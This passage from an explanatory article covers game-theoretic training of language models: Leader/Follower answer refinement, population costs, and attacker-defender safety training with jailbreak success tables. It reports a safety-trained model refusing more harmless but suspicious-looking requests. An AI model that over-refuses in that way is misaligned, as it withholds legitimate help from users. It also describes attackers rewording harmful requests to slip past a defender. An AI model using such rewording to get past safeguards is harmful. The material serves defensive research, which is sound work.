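| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |

The Nash policy does worse only because it can repeat an answer. A model that picks answers at random without repeating any would also reach 67% and 100%, so the advantage in this example does not depend on following the cycle.

One language model can play both Leader and Follower, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it plays Follower. Pásztor and colleagues first trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its Leader tied with a model trained by Nash-MD, and its Follower's answers beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time. When the Nash-MD model tried to improve its own answers, the new ones beat the originals only 49.3% of the time, so the training to refine answers mattered.

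They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

IFEval checks instructions that a program can verify, such as a required format. The Follower's answers were more popular but broke such instructions more often. The untrained model had the same problem in the Follower's role, possibly because the prompt is longer. Refinement also requires generating a second time for every answer, and the convergence guarantee covers only the average policy. Refinement suits open-ended writing better than tasks with strict requirements.

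### What a population would cost

Most reasons for storing a population of opponents do not apply to preference training. The game is symmetric, so one language model can play both sides. If training also penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, it can converge, at least in theory, without stored opponents.

PSRO would require considerable compute, because each round would add a full training run of a language model. Comparing every pair among 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, in both orders, takes about 306,000 calls to a judge. A league of language models is hard to justify when the only opponent is one the developers invented, but a few checkpoints are still worth keeping for tests.

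### Training against a real adversary

Safety training is different, because some users do look for weaknesses and share what they find. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train two language models together, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewords a request without changing its meaning, and the defender should help with harmless requests and respond safely to harmful ones.

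This game is not symmetric, and Paulus and colleagues argue that it should not be zero-sum either. If the attacker earned whatever the defender lost, it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

They also object to using one model for both roles, as *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) does, because a model that can write attacks on request is unsafe. But in that earlier work, self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker alone, so training both sides has value even when they share a model.

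The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter defender on three sets of test prompts:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to find weaknesses | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average of the weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

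A learning attacker helped, but less than direct comparisons and the moving average that the method uses to generate its training examples. In a similar experiment, safety training also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that a Llama model answered, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

Training one pair took 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours. Training a population of ten pairs would take up to 7,680 GPU-hours, not counting tests between them. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied PSRO to attackers and defenders, using models with 3 billion parameters. They conclude that the game has the shape of a spinning top, so training on it needs a population. They base this on how the spread of the payoffs changed during training, which is much weaker evidence than a count of cycles.

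The theory of Paulus and colleagues also suggests that a population may be unnecessary. The best response to a given request is the same whichever attacker wrote it, so a defender with unlimited capacity could handle all attackers at once. Old attacks become a problem because real networks forget how to respond to them.

Storing past attacks is a remedy that takes fewer resources than storing past attackers. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that attackers settle on a few successful approaches while defenders forget how to handle earlier ones. They reward the attacker for trying kinds of attack that are rare in a pool of past attacks, and mix attacks from the pool into the defender's training. They also record how often each attack succeeds and gradually discount old results, so an attack can become a priority again if the defender forgets how to handle it.

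However, the pool drops attacks that the defender reliably resists, and those could start working again later. Keeping dropped attacks in a separate archive and occasionally testing the defender on them is safer. A newly trained attacker should then test the frozen defender, since the pool contains only attacks that earlier attackers found. If new attackers keep succeeding in different ways, training against several attackers at once may be worth the extra computation.
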